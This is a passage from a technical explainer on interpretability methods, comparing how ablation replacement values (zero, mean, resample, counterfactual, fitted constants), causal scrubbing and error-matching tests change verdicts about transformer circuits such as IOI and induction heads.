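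Sparsity is a claim about the edges that are absent, and one experiment gives indirect evidence about it. FLUX tends to draw a red stop sign even when the prompt asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the image feature for red together with three text features, and compared ways of choosing those three. Across eight prompts of this kind, features chosen from the graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of images, compared with 56.2% for suppressing the red feature alone. Three features chosen without the graph, because they tend to be active together with the red feature, gave the requested colour almost as often (76.7%), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The interventions that used the graph were more selective, destroying the object in 13.8% of images instead of 21.7%.

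## How the replacement value changes the verdict

To ablate a component, a researcher has to replace its activation with some value, because no activation represents the component being absent. The same circuit can pass or fail depending on the value chosen.

### Five replacement rules

Let $A(x)$ be a component's output on prompt $x$, and let $D$ be a set of prompts. The table lists the main rules for replacing $A(x)$. In its last row, $M(x)$ is the model's output, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output when $a$ replaces $A(x)$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two outputs are.

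| Rule | Replacement | Information removed | Information left in place | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | All of it, including the component's usual level | None | Later components lose an offset they rely on |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}[A(x')]$ | What varies across $D$ | What is constant across $D$ | The average may be a value the model never produces |
| Resample | $A(x')$ for a random $x'$ in $D$ | What sets $x$ apart from the rest of $D$ | What is constant across $D$ | The donor's details contradict those of $x$ |
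| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is the prompt paired with $x$ | What differs between $x$ and $\pi(x)$ | Everything the two prompts share | Parts that handle the shared content go untested |
| Optimal | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,L(M_A(x,a), M(x))$ | What varies across $D$ | Whatever fixed value serves the model best | The fitted value may do work that the circuit should do |

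Many papers don't separate the counterfactual rule from resample ablation, since both copy an activation from another prompt.

A small example shows how far apart the rules can be. Suppose the metric needs two components at once (unlike $\min(1, a+b)$, where either was enough):

$$M = \max(0,\, a + b - 1)$$

Both components output 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half, so $M$ is also 1 or 0. At $a = b = 1$, the gradient of $M$ with respect to each component is 1, so a gradient-based circuit would contain both. Suppose someone proposes a circuit with only $b$ and tests it on the prompts where $a = b = 1$.

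| Rule applied to $a$ | Value written | $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual (from the other half) | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Resample (from all prompts) | 0 or 1 | 0.5 on average |
| Optimal | 1 | 1 |

The best constant is 1 because it gives the right output on both halves of the prompts. The circuit's score therefore ranges from zero to perfect depending on the replacement value, and both extremes are defensible. The component $a$ carries no information that $b$ doesn't, so a fixed 1 could replace it. But the trained model uses $a$ rather than a fixed 1, and its output disappears when $a$ is removed.

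In the earlier example, the component never outputs its mean of 0.5. With vectors, the mean can be even less typical. Suppose a component writes a different vector for each of $n$ names, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Their mean has length $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with 100 names it is a tenth as long as any vector the component writes. If the mean replaces the component's output, later components receive a faint mixture of all the names, and the next normalisation step may give everything else in the stream more weight.

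A counterfactual prompt avoids such mixtures, but Gao and colleagues found that a circuit can then omit components that handle content the two prompts share. In Greater-Than, for example, changing the first year from 1732 to 1701 makes every ending after 01 acceptable but doesn't test the components that make the model continue with two digits. Li and Janson add in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that the counterfactual activation still depends on the original prompt, so it can pass on information that helps with the task. They also point out that researchers have to design new pairs for each task, and that some tasks may not allow suitable pairs.

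The choice of donors for a mean or a resample similarly determines how much of the behaviour the circuit has to produce by itself. If every donor is an IOI sentence with other names, the ablated components still carry the information that a name should come next. If the donors are arbitrary web text, that information is lost too, and the circuit has to include the components that compute it.

### Corrupting a clean run or restoring a counterfactual one

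The direction of patching and the set of patched components can also vary. Miller and colleagues list four combinations, each of which sets a different target for a good circuit.

| Starting run | Activations to overwrite | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit's | The behaviour disappears |
| Clean | Everything else | The behaviour survives |
| Counterfactual | The circuit's | The behaviour returns |
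| Counterfactual | Everything else | The behaviour stays absent |

Ablating everything outside the circuit in a clean run can give a different result from restoring the circuit in a counterfactual run, even though both are meant to leave the circuit with clean activations and the rest with counterfactual ones. The results can differ when a component in the circuit depends on one outside it. Suppose component $P$ finds the repeated name, $Q$ uses $P$'s output to choose the answer, and the proposed circuit contains only $Q$. Restoring $Q$ means pasting in its output from the clean run, which already reflects $P$'s clean output, so the model gives the right answer. In the ablation test, $Q$ has to recompute its output from $P$'s counterfactual value, and it fails. A circuit can therefore pass the restoration test even if it omits the earlier steps of the mechanism. As Miller and colleagues put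 it, the signal from the clean prompt can flow through edges that the circuit doesn't include.

The result of a restoration also depends on how the researcher damaged the run. Researchers use causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, to find the components that recall a fact, such as the city that completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The usual version adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, restores a few layers at a time, and measures how much of the correct answer's lost probability comes back. Li and Janson instead replaced those embeddings with a fitted constant, which they tested on held-out prompts.

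With a fitted constant as the replacement value, restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token in GPT-2 XL brought back 42.6% of the lost probability. The highest value with noise was 20.2%. For groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23, the average was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Li and Janson conclude that using the constant locates the important layers more precisely. They fitted it to make the remaining loss small after restoration, which may partly explain the higher peak, but the lower values elsewhere are harder to explain that way.

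### Testing the IOI circuit again

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method to test their circuits. The studies differed in the units of the graph, whether they ablated nodes, edges or whole paths, the replacement value, the token positions, and the direction and target of the patching. To find out how much such choices matter, Miller and colleagues varied the tests on published circuits.

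Wang and colleagues had obtained their 87% on IOI with mean ablation. They averaged over about seven of their three-name sentences per template, and they kept each head in the circuit only at the token positions where they had assigned it a role. These are the effects of changing one choice at a time:

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
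| Resample instead of using means | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the means from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only prompts that repeat the second name (Mary, John, John) | Lower than with John, Mary, John |
| Average the percentages of single prompts | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions. The test that matches this description ablates all other edges, and its median score was well over 100%. By this measure, the edges outside the circuit work against the right answer on balance. Ablating nodes can't reveal this, because heads in the circuit keep all their edges to each other, including any that the circuit leaves out.

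The drop under resampling was statistically significant for nodes ($p = 0.00001$) but not for edges. It probably has the same cause as the effect of the reference set's size. If a component's activation has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared distance between an average over $n$ donors and the true mean is $\sigma^2/n$. Resample ablation is the case $n = 1$, and ideal mean ablation is the limit of very large $n$. Each added sentence removes some of the donors' individual details from the replacement, and faithfulness rose steadily as the set grew. A paper that reports "mean ablation" without the number of prompts therefore doesn't fully specify its replacement rule.

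The order of averaging matters because some prompts have a logit difference close to zero. Suppose the full model has differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 3 out of 4.1, or 73%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 1,000%, which average to 525%. In the real data, some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

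Even among ordinary prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. An average of 87% therefore doesn't mean that the circuit accounts for most of the behaviour on a typical prompt. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's scores should also have low variance, because a good average may come from errors that cancel out.

### Circuits for other tasks

The Docstring circuit comes from a four-layer model without MLPs. The model's task is to continue a Python function's documentation with the name of the next argument. Heimersheim and Janiak had tested the circuit by resampling nodes at all positions. Miller and colleagues found that mean ablation of edges gave a much better score than resampling them, so the choice of method could have raised or lowered Heimersheim and Janiak's confidence in their circuit. Restricting the circuit to the token positions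 in its description lowered the scores, which suggests that its heads do important work at other positions.

In the Sports Players task, Pythia-2.8B has to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. If every component is at its mean, the model is right about 33% of the time, as it would be by guessing. If every activation comes from the paired prompt, accuracy is 0%, because the athlete in that prompt always plays a different sport and the model names that sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, and far more under means. An accuracy of 33% would thus be no achievement under means, but a real recovery under resampling. (The circuit's discoverers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have the full circuit, so the 0% doesn't refute them.)

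Trained models have no agreed correct circuit to check a result against, so Miller and colleagues also used two tiny transformers made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a transformer's weights. One of them outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An edge from the input to an attention head in the second layer supplies only the positions of the tokens. These positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves them intact and the edge can be left out of the circuit. Zero ablation erases them, so the circuit needs the edge when tested that way.

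The study that introduced ACDC tested three search methods on these models, including one that ranks components by gradients. All three use or approximate resampling, but the study graded them against the circuits that zero ablation requires, and none recovered those circuits completely. Miller and colleagues changed two of the methods to score edges instead of nodes, then graded all three against the circuits that resampling requires. All three scored perfectly. The gradient method had looked worse than it was because the original reference circuits were based on a different replacement rule.

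This is the clearest support for Miller and colleagues' conclusion that the ablation partly determines the task. Either circuit for the "x" model can be right, depending on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if that decision is taken as given. But they don't leave every choice open. They say a circuit defined by edges should be tested on edges, and one defined at particular positions should be tested at those positions.

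### Fitting the constant

Li and Janson think the best way to measure a component's importance is to replace its output with the constant that does the least harm. They want to know how well the model could do without the component, and they separate two kinds of damage from an ablation. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or may conflict with information from other components. They choose the least harmful constant because only deletion measures the component's importance.

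Zero, mean and resample ablation all use a replacement value that doesn't depend on the current prompt, and no such value, constant or random, has a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. A random value's expected loss is an average of the losses from fixed values, so at least one fixed value does no worse than that average, and the optimal constant does at least as well as that fixed value. This proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, where the value depends on the prompt. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

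Li and Janson measured the loss from ablating each head and each MLP in GPT-2 small on IOI. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. They attribute the rest of the loss under those three methods to spoofing. The ranking of components under optimal ablation was also the closest to the ranking under counterfactual ablation, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation.

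The gap persists for whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for the best circuit under each rule by training a probability of keeping each edge. They measured loss as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the model's. At 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

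Edge attribution patching can't optimise a circuit for optimal ablation, because the best replacement constants depend on which other edges are missing, and gradients from the intact model don't capture that dependence. Li and Janson therefore had to select the method's circuits for counterfactual ablation and then evaluate them under optimal ablation.

A fitted constant may make a circuit look better than it is. It can't carry information about whether Mary or John is the answer, but it can set the rest of the network to a state that suits the circuit. In the example with $\max(0, a+b-1)$, the constant made up completely for a missing component that the model needs. Fitting can also adjust many numbers, about 120,000 if each of the 156 heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small gets a vector of 768, and Li and Janson fitted the constants together with the circuit. Checking the result on new prompts wouldn't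 rule this problem out, because the constant of 1 in the example works on every prompt.

Li and Janson's main evidence that optimal ablation is a good way to evaluate circuits comes from circuits that researchers found by hand. Under the other rules, their search found circuits with fewer edges than the hand-found ones and losses 84–85% lower on IOI and 70–84% lower on Greater-Than. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had losses only 29% and 42% lower, respectively. If the hand-found circuits contain the parts that matter, they should rank near the top under a good measure, as they do under this one. But a rule that penalizes omissions only lightly would also narrow the gap between good circuits and mediocre ones. Fitting constants to random circuits of the same size and measuring their losses could tell these explanations apart.

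Optimal ablation is a fair test of whether a circuit contains enough information for the task, but it is less suited to testing whether the circuit contains everything the model uses.

### Removing a circuit and keeping only the circuit

The choice of rule matters much less when the test removes the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, compared both tests on a model with GPT-2 small's architecture that he had trained himself. Its 46,080 units are single MLP neurons and single attention-head channels. He selected the circuits by each unit's signed contribution to the predicted token's logit, without using gradients.

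| Replacement | Prediction changes when the circuit is removed | Prediction survives when only the circuit is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resample | 75% | 3% |

Removing a unit that contributes a lot eliminates its contribution whatever the replacement value, so the removal scores differ by only seven points. The other test replaces the values of nearly every unit in the model, so its verdict depends mostly on the replacement values.

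Replacing values with zero is the most lenient rule here, which Oskin explains by cancellation. Many units push the predicted token's logit down, and in this model their combined effect is typically 20 times the net total that all the units add. Suppose the circuit adds 9 to the logit, while the other units add 201 and subtract 200. Zeroing the other units removes both large sums and leaves only the circuit's 9. Under resampling, the sums come from another prompt and no longer match. If the other units now add 180 and subtract 200, they lower the logit by 20, which outweighs the circuit's 9. Because zeroing removes the units outside the circuit that push the logit down, the logit can even end up higher than in the intact model.

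Oskin's figures don't show how much of the gap has this cause. Resampled activations also carry information that favours the donor's next token, which Li and Janson call spoofing. A resampled background can therefore make the circuit fail by promoting a competing token. On either explanation, when the 33% is used to test whether the circuit is sufficient, it is due in large part to the removal of competition.

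Small differences between such scores deserve little weight. When Oskin compared two ways of choosing the kept units, one scored 22 points higher than the other on 28 predictions but 5 points lower on 150. But the 30-point gap between 33% and 3% is larger than that 22-point lead, and replacing units with means or with resampled values gives similar scores.

Removal tests also held up in a larger study of circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI, two-digit addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top-scoring 10% of units as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. They did this once with whole heads and MLPs as the units, and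 once with single MLP neurons.

The experiments tested whether circuits are consistent, meaning that the same units recur from prompt to prompt, and whether they are specific to their task. The EAP-IG task circuit typically covered 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit when the units were heads and MLPs, but 3.9% when they were neurons.

To measure what a circuit does, Li and Subramani set it to zero and compared the accuracy with that after removing a random set $R$ of the same size and composition:

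$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(R\text{ removed}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact model})}$$

The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is removed. The tests were then repeated using means from each task's counterfactual prompts as the replacement values.

| Circuits | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap in points, zero | Specificity gap in points, mean |
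|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, heads and MLPs | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| RelP, heads and MLPs | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| EAP-IG, neurons | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| RelP, neurons | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

All the main conclusions hold whether ablated units are set to zero or to their means. In both cases, removing another task's circuit of heads and MLPs does about as much damage as removing the task's own, whereas removing a neuron circuit mostly damages its own task. The result on consistency can't depend on the replacement value, because Li and Subramani counted recurring units before ablating anything. The results changed most for RelP's neuron circuits in two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, where switching from zeros to means lowered necessity from 0.48 to 0.39 in one and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other. The specificity gap for addition also grew under means in three of the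 models.

Part of the agreement may come from how destructive the removals are. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLPs, and an average EAP-IG circuit for an addition prompt contains 23.7 of them. The task's circuit must therefore contain at least 22, and a model without 22 of its 26 MLPs will probably fail at any task under any replacement rule. This also means that no control set of equal size and composition exists for this circuit, so its necessity score is hard to interpret.

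Changing the attribution method mattered more than changing the replacement. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23% of the heads and MLPs in their union, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. A removal test under a second replacement rule can't detect this disagreement between methods, since both methods' circuits can pass the test.

The study also found an IOI circuit that removal did not confirm. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani zeroed the 256 SAE features that recur across IOI prompts, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead removed each prompt's own top features, the right name became far less likely. They infer that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that pick out the name vary by prompt.

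### When unnatural activations matter

Resample ablation gives each component a value it really produces, but the combination of values can still be unnatural. In the example with $\max(0, a+b-1)$, resampling $a$ alone often pairs $a = 0$ with $b = 1$, which never happens in the intact model. Li and Janson warn that such contradictory information can make later activations incoherent, because training never prepared the model for it. A counterfactual prompt that shares most of its words with the original makes contradictions rarer, which Li and Janson consider the main reason such prompts are popular.

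Unnatural replacements don't always do the most damage. Zeros typically did the most when Li and Janson ablated single heads and MLPs, but the least when Oskin replaced nearly everything. Oskin's result for zeros is a counterexample to Gao and colleagues' argument that unnatural activations rarely help a circuit. His score for mean ablation was close to his score for resampling, so it gives little reason to think that mean ablation is similarly lenient.

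Some of the distortion comes from normalisation, and a better metric can remove it. Oskin points out that removing many units shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and inflates all the logits. The right token's logit can then rise even as the model becomes less able to predict that token. In some of the other models he tested, the change in this logit disagreed with the change in the margin, which is the right token's logit minus the highest other logit, in up to 45% of cases. He therefore recommends using the margin. Like the logit difference used for IOI, the margin still grows if every logit is multiplied by the same factor, but its sign stays the same.

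Oskin also tested whether his circuits are small because he zeroes the other units. He first searched for the smallest set of units that still produces the predicted token when every other unit at that position is set to zero. He had found that a fixed linear map of a layer's input accounts for about three quarters of what the layer adds to the stream. To make the background more natural, he ran a second search in which the removed units contributed what this map predicts instead of zeros. The median circuit had 16 units with zeros and 18 with the map, after he excluded the quarter of predictions that the map got right by itself.

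Small circuits can also produce a prediction against a realistic background. But Oskin ran a separate search for each background, and every step of a search checks whether the circuit still gives the known answer. The circuits' similar sizes therefore don't show that one found against zeros would still work against the map or against activations from another prompt.

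## Causal scrubbing and statistical tests of a circuit

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit has the right parts, but not whether researchers have correctly described what those parts do. If they say that a head detects repeated names, keeping that head and ablating the rest can't test their description, because the head behaves the same whether or not the description is right. Causal scrubbing, published in 2022 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tests the parts and the description together.

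### Swapping activations that should mean the same

An explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable. If a head only detects whether a name occurs twice, its output on one prompt with a repeated name should work just as well in any other such prompt. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, write an explanation as a hypothesis made of three things:

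- a graph $G$ of the model's actual computation
- a smaller graph $I$, the interpretation, whose nodes compute features that a person can understand
- a map that assigns each node of $I$ to the node of $G$ that is supposed to represent it.

The hypothesis treats every other node of $G$ as unimportant. Each node of $I$ also sorts the inputs into classes, since two inputs are equivalent at a node if its feature has the same value on both. The test then makes as many swaps as the hypothesis allows, working backwards from the output:

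1. Draw a reference input from the dataset. Its label is the answer that the output has to match.
2. For each important input to the current node, draw a new prompt on which that input's feature has the same value as on the reference.
3. Compute the important input's activation by repeating this procedure one level further back, with the new prompt as the reference.
4. For all the unimportant inputs to the node, draw one prompt at random and use their activations on it.
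5. Run the node on these activations. At the output, record the loss, and average it over many references.

The usual score is the fraction of the loss recovered:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_0 - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_0$ is the loss under a baseline that explains nothing, such as shuffling the labels. The score can be negative or exceed 100%. In the worst case, the number of activations to compute grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation, because the algorithm follows every path separately.

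*Causal scrubbing* illustrates the method with a small function, and the scores are easy to calculate if the inputs are dice rolls. Each input is three rolls, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. Component A outputs 1 if $z_1 > 3$, B outputs 1 if $z_2 > 3$, and D outputs 1 if A or B does. A fourth component reads $z_3$, but D doesn't use it. The correct label is 1 if $z_1$ or $z_2$ is above 3, so the model is always right. If the labels were shuffled, it would be wrong 37.5% of the time.

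Suppose the hypothesis describes all of this correctly and the reference is (5, 2, 1), for which the answer is 1. For D, the algorithm may draw any input with the same answer, say (1, 6, 4). A's activation must then come from an input that agrees with (1, 6, 4) about whether $z_1 > 3$, such as (2, 5, 5), and B's from one that agrees about $z_2$, such as (3, 4, 1). A outputs 0 and B outputs 1, the reverse of their outputs on the reference, but D still gives the right answer.

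| Hypothesis | Error after scrubbing | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A checks $z_1 > 3$ and B checks $z_2 > 3$ | 0% | 100% |
| A checks $z_1 > 3$ and B is unimportant | 25% | 33% |
| A checks whether $z_1$ is even and B checks $z_2 > 3$ | 26% | 31% |

The last hypothesis includes exactly the right components, so resampling everything outside the circuit would leave the error at zero. Scrubbing reveals the mistake by replacing A's output for a 6 with its output for a 2, which the hypothesis allows.

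### Induction heads

An induction head helps a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "urs" again. The head attends to the "ley" that followed the first "urs" and copies it to the output.

In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team tested the standard account of how induction heads work on a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. They found two induction heads in the second layer and chose text where induction was likely to help. The model's loss on this text was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when they fed the induction heads an unrelated text, and they used this higher loss as the zero point.

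In the standard account, the head's query depends only on the current token. Its key comes from a first-layer head that copies information from the previous token, and its value (the vector it copies to the output) depends only on the token it attends to. The team scrubbed everything else from each of these inputs, first separately and then together, and loosened the hypothesis where it failed.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
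|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads on nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed in queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads, in queries, as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

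(The introduction of the post gives the final figure as 89%, but its results and the main post both give 86%.)

In every row, the joint score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. Three claims that each look tolerable can therefore combine into a poor explanation, and testing one path at a time would miss this.

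The team preferred the last hypothesis to the one that scored 91%, because it is more specific about the mechanism and allows more swaps. Leaving heads out of the swaps is an easy way to raise the score, so a recovered percentage is only meaningful alongside the claims being tested.

The 86% also supports a claim about paths through the model, not about what its activations mean. In this study, the interpretation was the model's own graph with some edges removed, and each remaining node stood for its exact value. The experiments therefore amount to resample ablation along chosen paths, and they never swapped two different activations that are equivalent under a human description.

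### Matching brackets

The team's other study did test descriptions, using a three-layer transformer with two heads per layer that had learned to tell whether a string of brackets is balanced. The team proposed that three heads send the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing brackets, and the third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. The team also made claims about how these heads get their information.

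| Hypothesis | Loss | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% |
| What the three heads send to the output | 0.30 | 93% |
| The same, plus the inputs of the two counting heads | 0.53 | 88% |
| The same, plus the inputs of the depth head | 0.68 | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% |

The more specific claims allow more swaps, up to 51 different inputs in a single run, so we should expect the score to fall somewhat. But the full explanation's 72% is lower than a model could score by ignoring its input. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a model that always assigned that probability would have a loss of 0.57, which is a score of 87% on this scale.

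One of the authors agreed that they should have reported this comparison, but still considered the explanation meaningful. The model is extremely confident, and it stays confident after scrubbing even when it is wrong, which the loss penalizes heavily. Recalibrating the scrubbed model's outputs would probably help a lot. The scrubbed model's accuracy of 82% gives this defence modest support, since always answering "unbalanced" would be right about 74% of the time.

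The baseline matters here just as the empty circuit does for faithfulness. The bracket study's zero point is a confident model with random labels, which is very easy to beat, while the induction study's is a working model without its induction heads, so the two studies' percentages can't be compared. A few months after *Causal scrubbing*, one of its authors wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and proposed judging explanations by whether they help with some other task, such as constructing adversarial examples.

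Variengien, a co-author of the IOI study, also scrubbed its circuit. He left every MLP in place and separated the heads' queries, keys and values by token position, as in the published diagram. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of both projects, later described the IOI results as mediocre. Even the circuits of the weight-sparse transformers, which Gao and colleagues trained to be simple, fell short of the standard set by causal scrubbing.

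Shlegeris concluded that faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models are out of reach, and the team gave up interpretability research. He suspects that few others adopted the test because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that the method had worked fairly well on toy models, including one that performs modular arithmetic. The low scores elsewhere fit Shlegeris's view, but they also fit a reader's worry that the test is too strict for a circuit.

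### False hypotheses that pass

A high score isn't proof of a good explanation either, since the easiest way to get one is to claim very little. In the dice example, someone could treat the whole model as one node that outputs the right answer. Every swap would then exchange inputs with the same answer, and the hypothesis would recover 100% without describing anything inside the model.

For the same reason, scrubbing can't distinguish two accounts of a node's internal workings if both imply the same outputs. The hypothesis that a node sorts a list, for example, is compatible with every sorting algorithm. To test which algorithm the model uses, researchers have to split the node into smaller steps and make claims about each.

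Features that always occur together in the dataset cause a similar problem, because they define the same classes. Even a strong correlation between features can hide a mistake. The bracket study first described the two counting heads as checking only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match. That version recovered 88%, and the score gave no sign that a check on the first bracket was missing. Adding that check raised the score to 93%.

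The dataset also limits which swaps are possible. A hypothesis may say that any prompt with the same two names in the same positions could be swapped in, but the dataset may contain only one such prompt. Continuous features are also hard to handle, because scrubbing swaps activations only when the feature values are exactly equal. The authors call it inconsistent to be this strict about swaps and then accept hypotheses that recover less than 100%. They experimented with a version that allows approximate matches but hadn't settled how to combine hypotheses in it.

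Averaging the loss allows errors to cancel. Suppose a model should output a bit $z$, but a distracting word in a fifth of the prompts makes it output the opposite, so it is wrong 20% of the time. If the hypothesis omits the distractor, scrubbing takes the word's presence or absence from a random prompt, which again flips a fifth of the answers. The error rate is still 20%, and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. But the errors now occur on mostly different prompts, and the scrubbed model reproduces 80% of the original model's right answers and only 20% of its wrong ones.

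*Causal scrubbing* gives other cases in which an omission helps the score. One is leaving out heads that work against the right answer, such as the negative heads in IOI. Another arises when two contributions to the output, $u$ and $v$, are correlated. The variance of their sum is

$$\mathrm{Var}(u+v) = \mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(v) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(u,v)$$

Resampling them from separate prompts removes the last term. If the covariance is positive and the variation hurts performance, the scrubbed model performs better than it should.

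The authors reply that a later argument can overturn any interpretability argument, and that these failures come from hypotheses that are too vague. They propose an adversary who may add detail to a hypothesis wherever this changes the result most. If the hypothesis had omitted the negative heads, the adversary would put them back. But putting the distracting word back leaves the average error at 20%, so the adversary would also need a score that compares individual prompts.

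The reason for using averages was that some of what a model does may be noise, and a test that required every output to match would also require an explanation of the noise. Whether this justifies using averages depends on whether a model's mistakes have causes that researchers can find.

### Whether a circuit makes the model's mistakes

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared circuits with the full model prompt by prompt. They wrote $\hat y_M$ for the model's answer, $\hat y_C$ for the circuit's and $y$ for the right one, and measured agreement separately on the model's successes and errors:

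$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\hat y_C = \hat y_M \mid \hat y_M \neq y)$$

When the model gets a prompt wrong, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 IOI prompts when it had to choose between the two names, so a circuit could reproduce none of these errors and still agree with the model on more than 99% of the prompts.

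The table gives the results for IOI. Edge Pruning uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. The other circuits come from ACDC, EAP-IG, and a manual analysis by Wang and colleagues.

| Circuit | Faithfulness, means | Successes, means | Errors, means | Successes, resampled | Errors, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
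| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

With only two possible answers, random guessing would reproduce half of the model's errors. Under mean ablation, all four circuits reproduce fewer than half because they usually give the right answer where the model doesn't. The manual circuit seems to improve under resampling, but its accuracy also falls by over eight points on the prompts that the model gets right, so part of the improvement comes from a higher error rate. EAP-IG reproduces the most errors under both ablation rules, but its circuit has a fifth of the model's edges and is far larger than the other two edge circuits.

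ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning all selected edges by how well the circuit matched the model's full output distribution, including on inputs the model got wrong. In a separate experiment with ACDC, Zhang, Geng and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight. This raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on successes from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Errors might also be hard to reproduce just because they are close calls, where the model favors the wrong answer by such a small margin that any slight difference between circuit and model can reverse it. The researchers therefore compared errors with successes that had equally small margins. Agreement with the model was still lower on errors for every IOI circuit and most Docstring circuits. On multiple-choice science questions, the gap often shrank, and in one case it reversed. A circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's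 edges agreed with the model on 80.0% of all successes, but on only 46.7% of the close ones and 54.9% of the errors, so its agreement was low on close calls in general.

The gap is small on Docstring, where EAP-IG's circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its successes under mean ablation. Reporting only the difference between these rates would make the circuit look excellent, although it disagrees with the model on about a third of the prompts.

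Zhang, Geng and colleagues then searched for heads missing from the manual IOI circuit. They used gradients to shortlist heads at particular token positions, then tested these with real interventions. They added those that most improved the circuit's agreement with the model on prompts the model got wrong, without losing much agreement on prompts it got right. The search added 63 head-position pairs. They tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong.

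| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Successes reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Manual circuit | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| Manual circuit plus a constant bias towards the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.9% |
| Manual circuit plus matched random additions | 17.3–41.3% | not given |
| Manual circuit plus the selected additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |

The controls matter because adding anything to a circuit, or making it err more often, could raise its agreement on errors. Neither explains an increase to 75.1%. The same few dozen additions reproduced most of these errors on new prompts, so those errors weren't noise in the sense that *Causal Scrubbing* describes.

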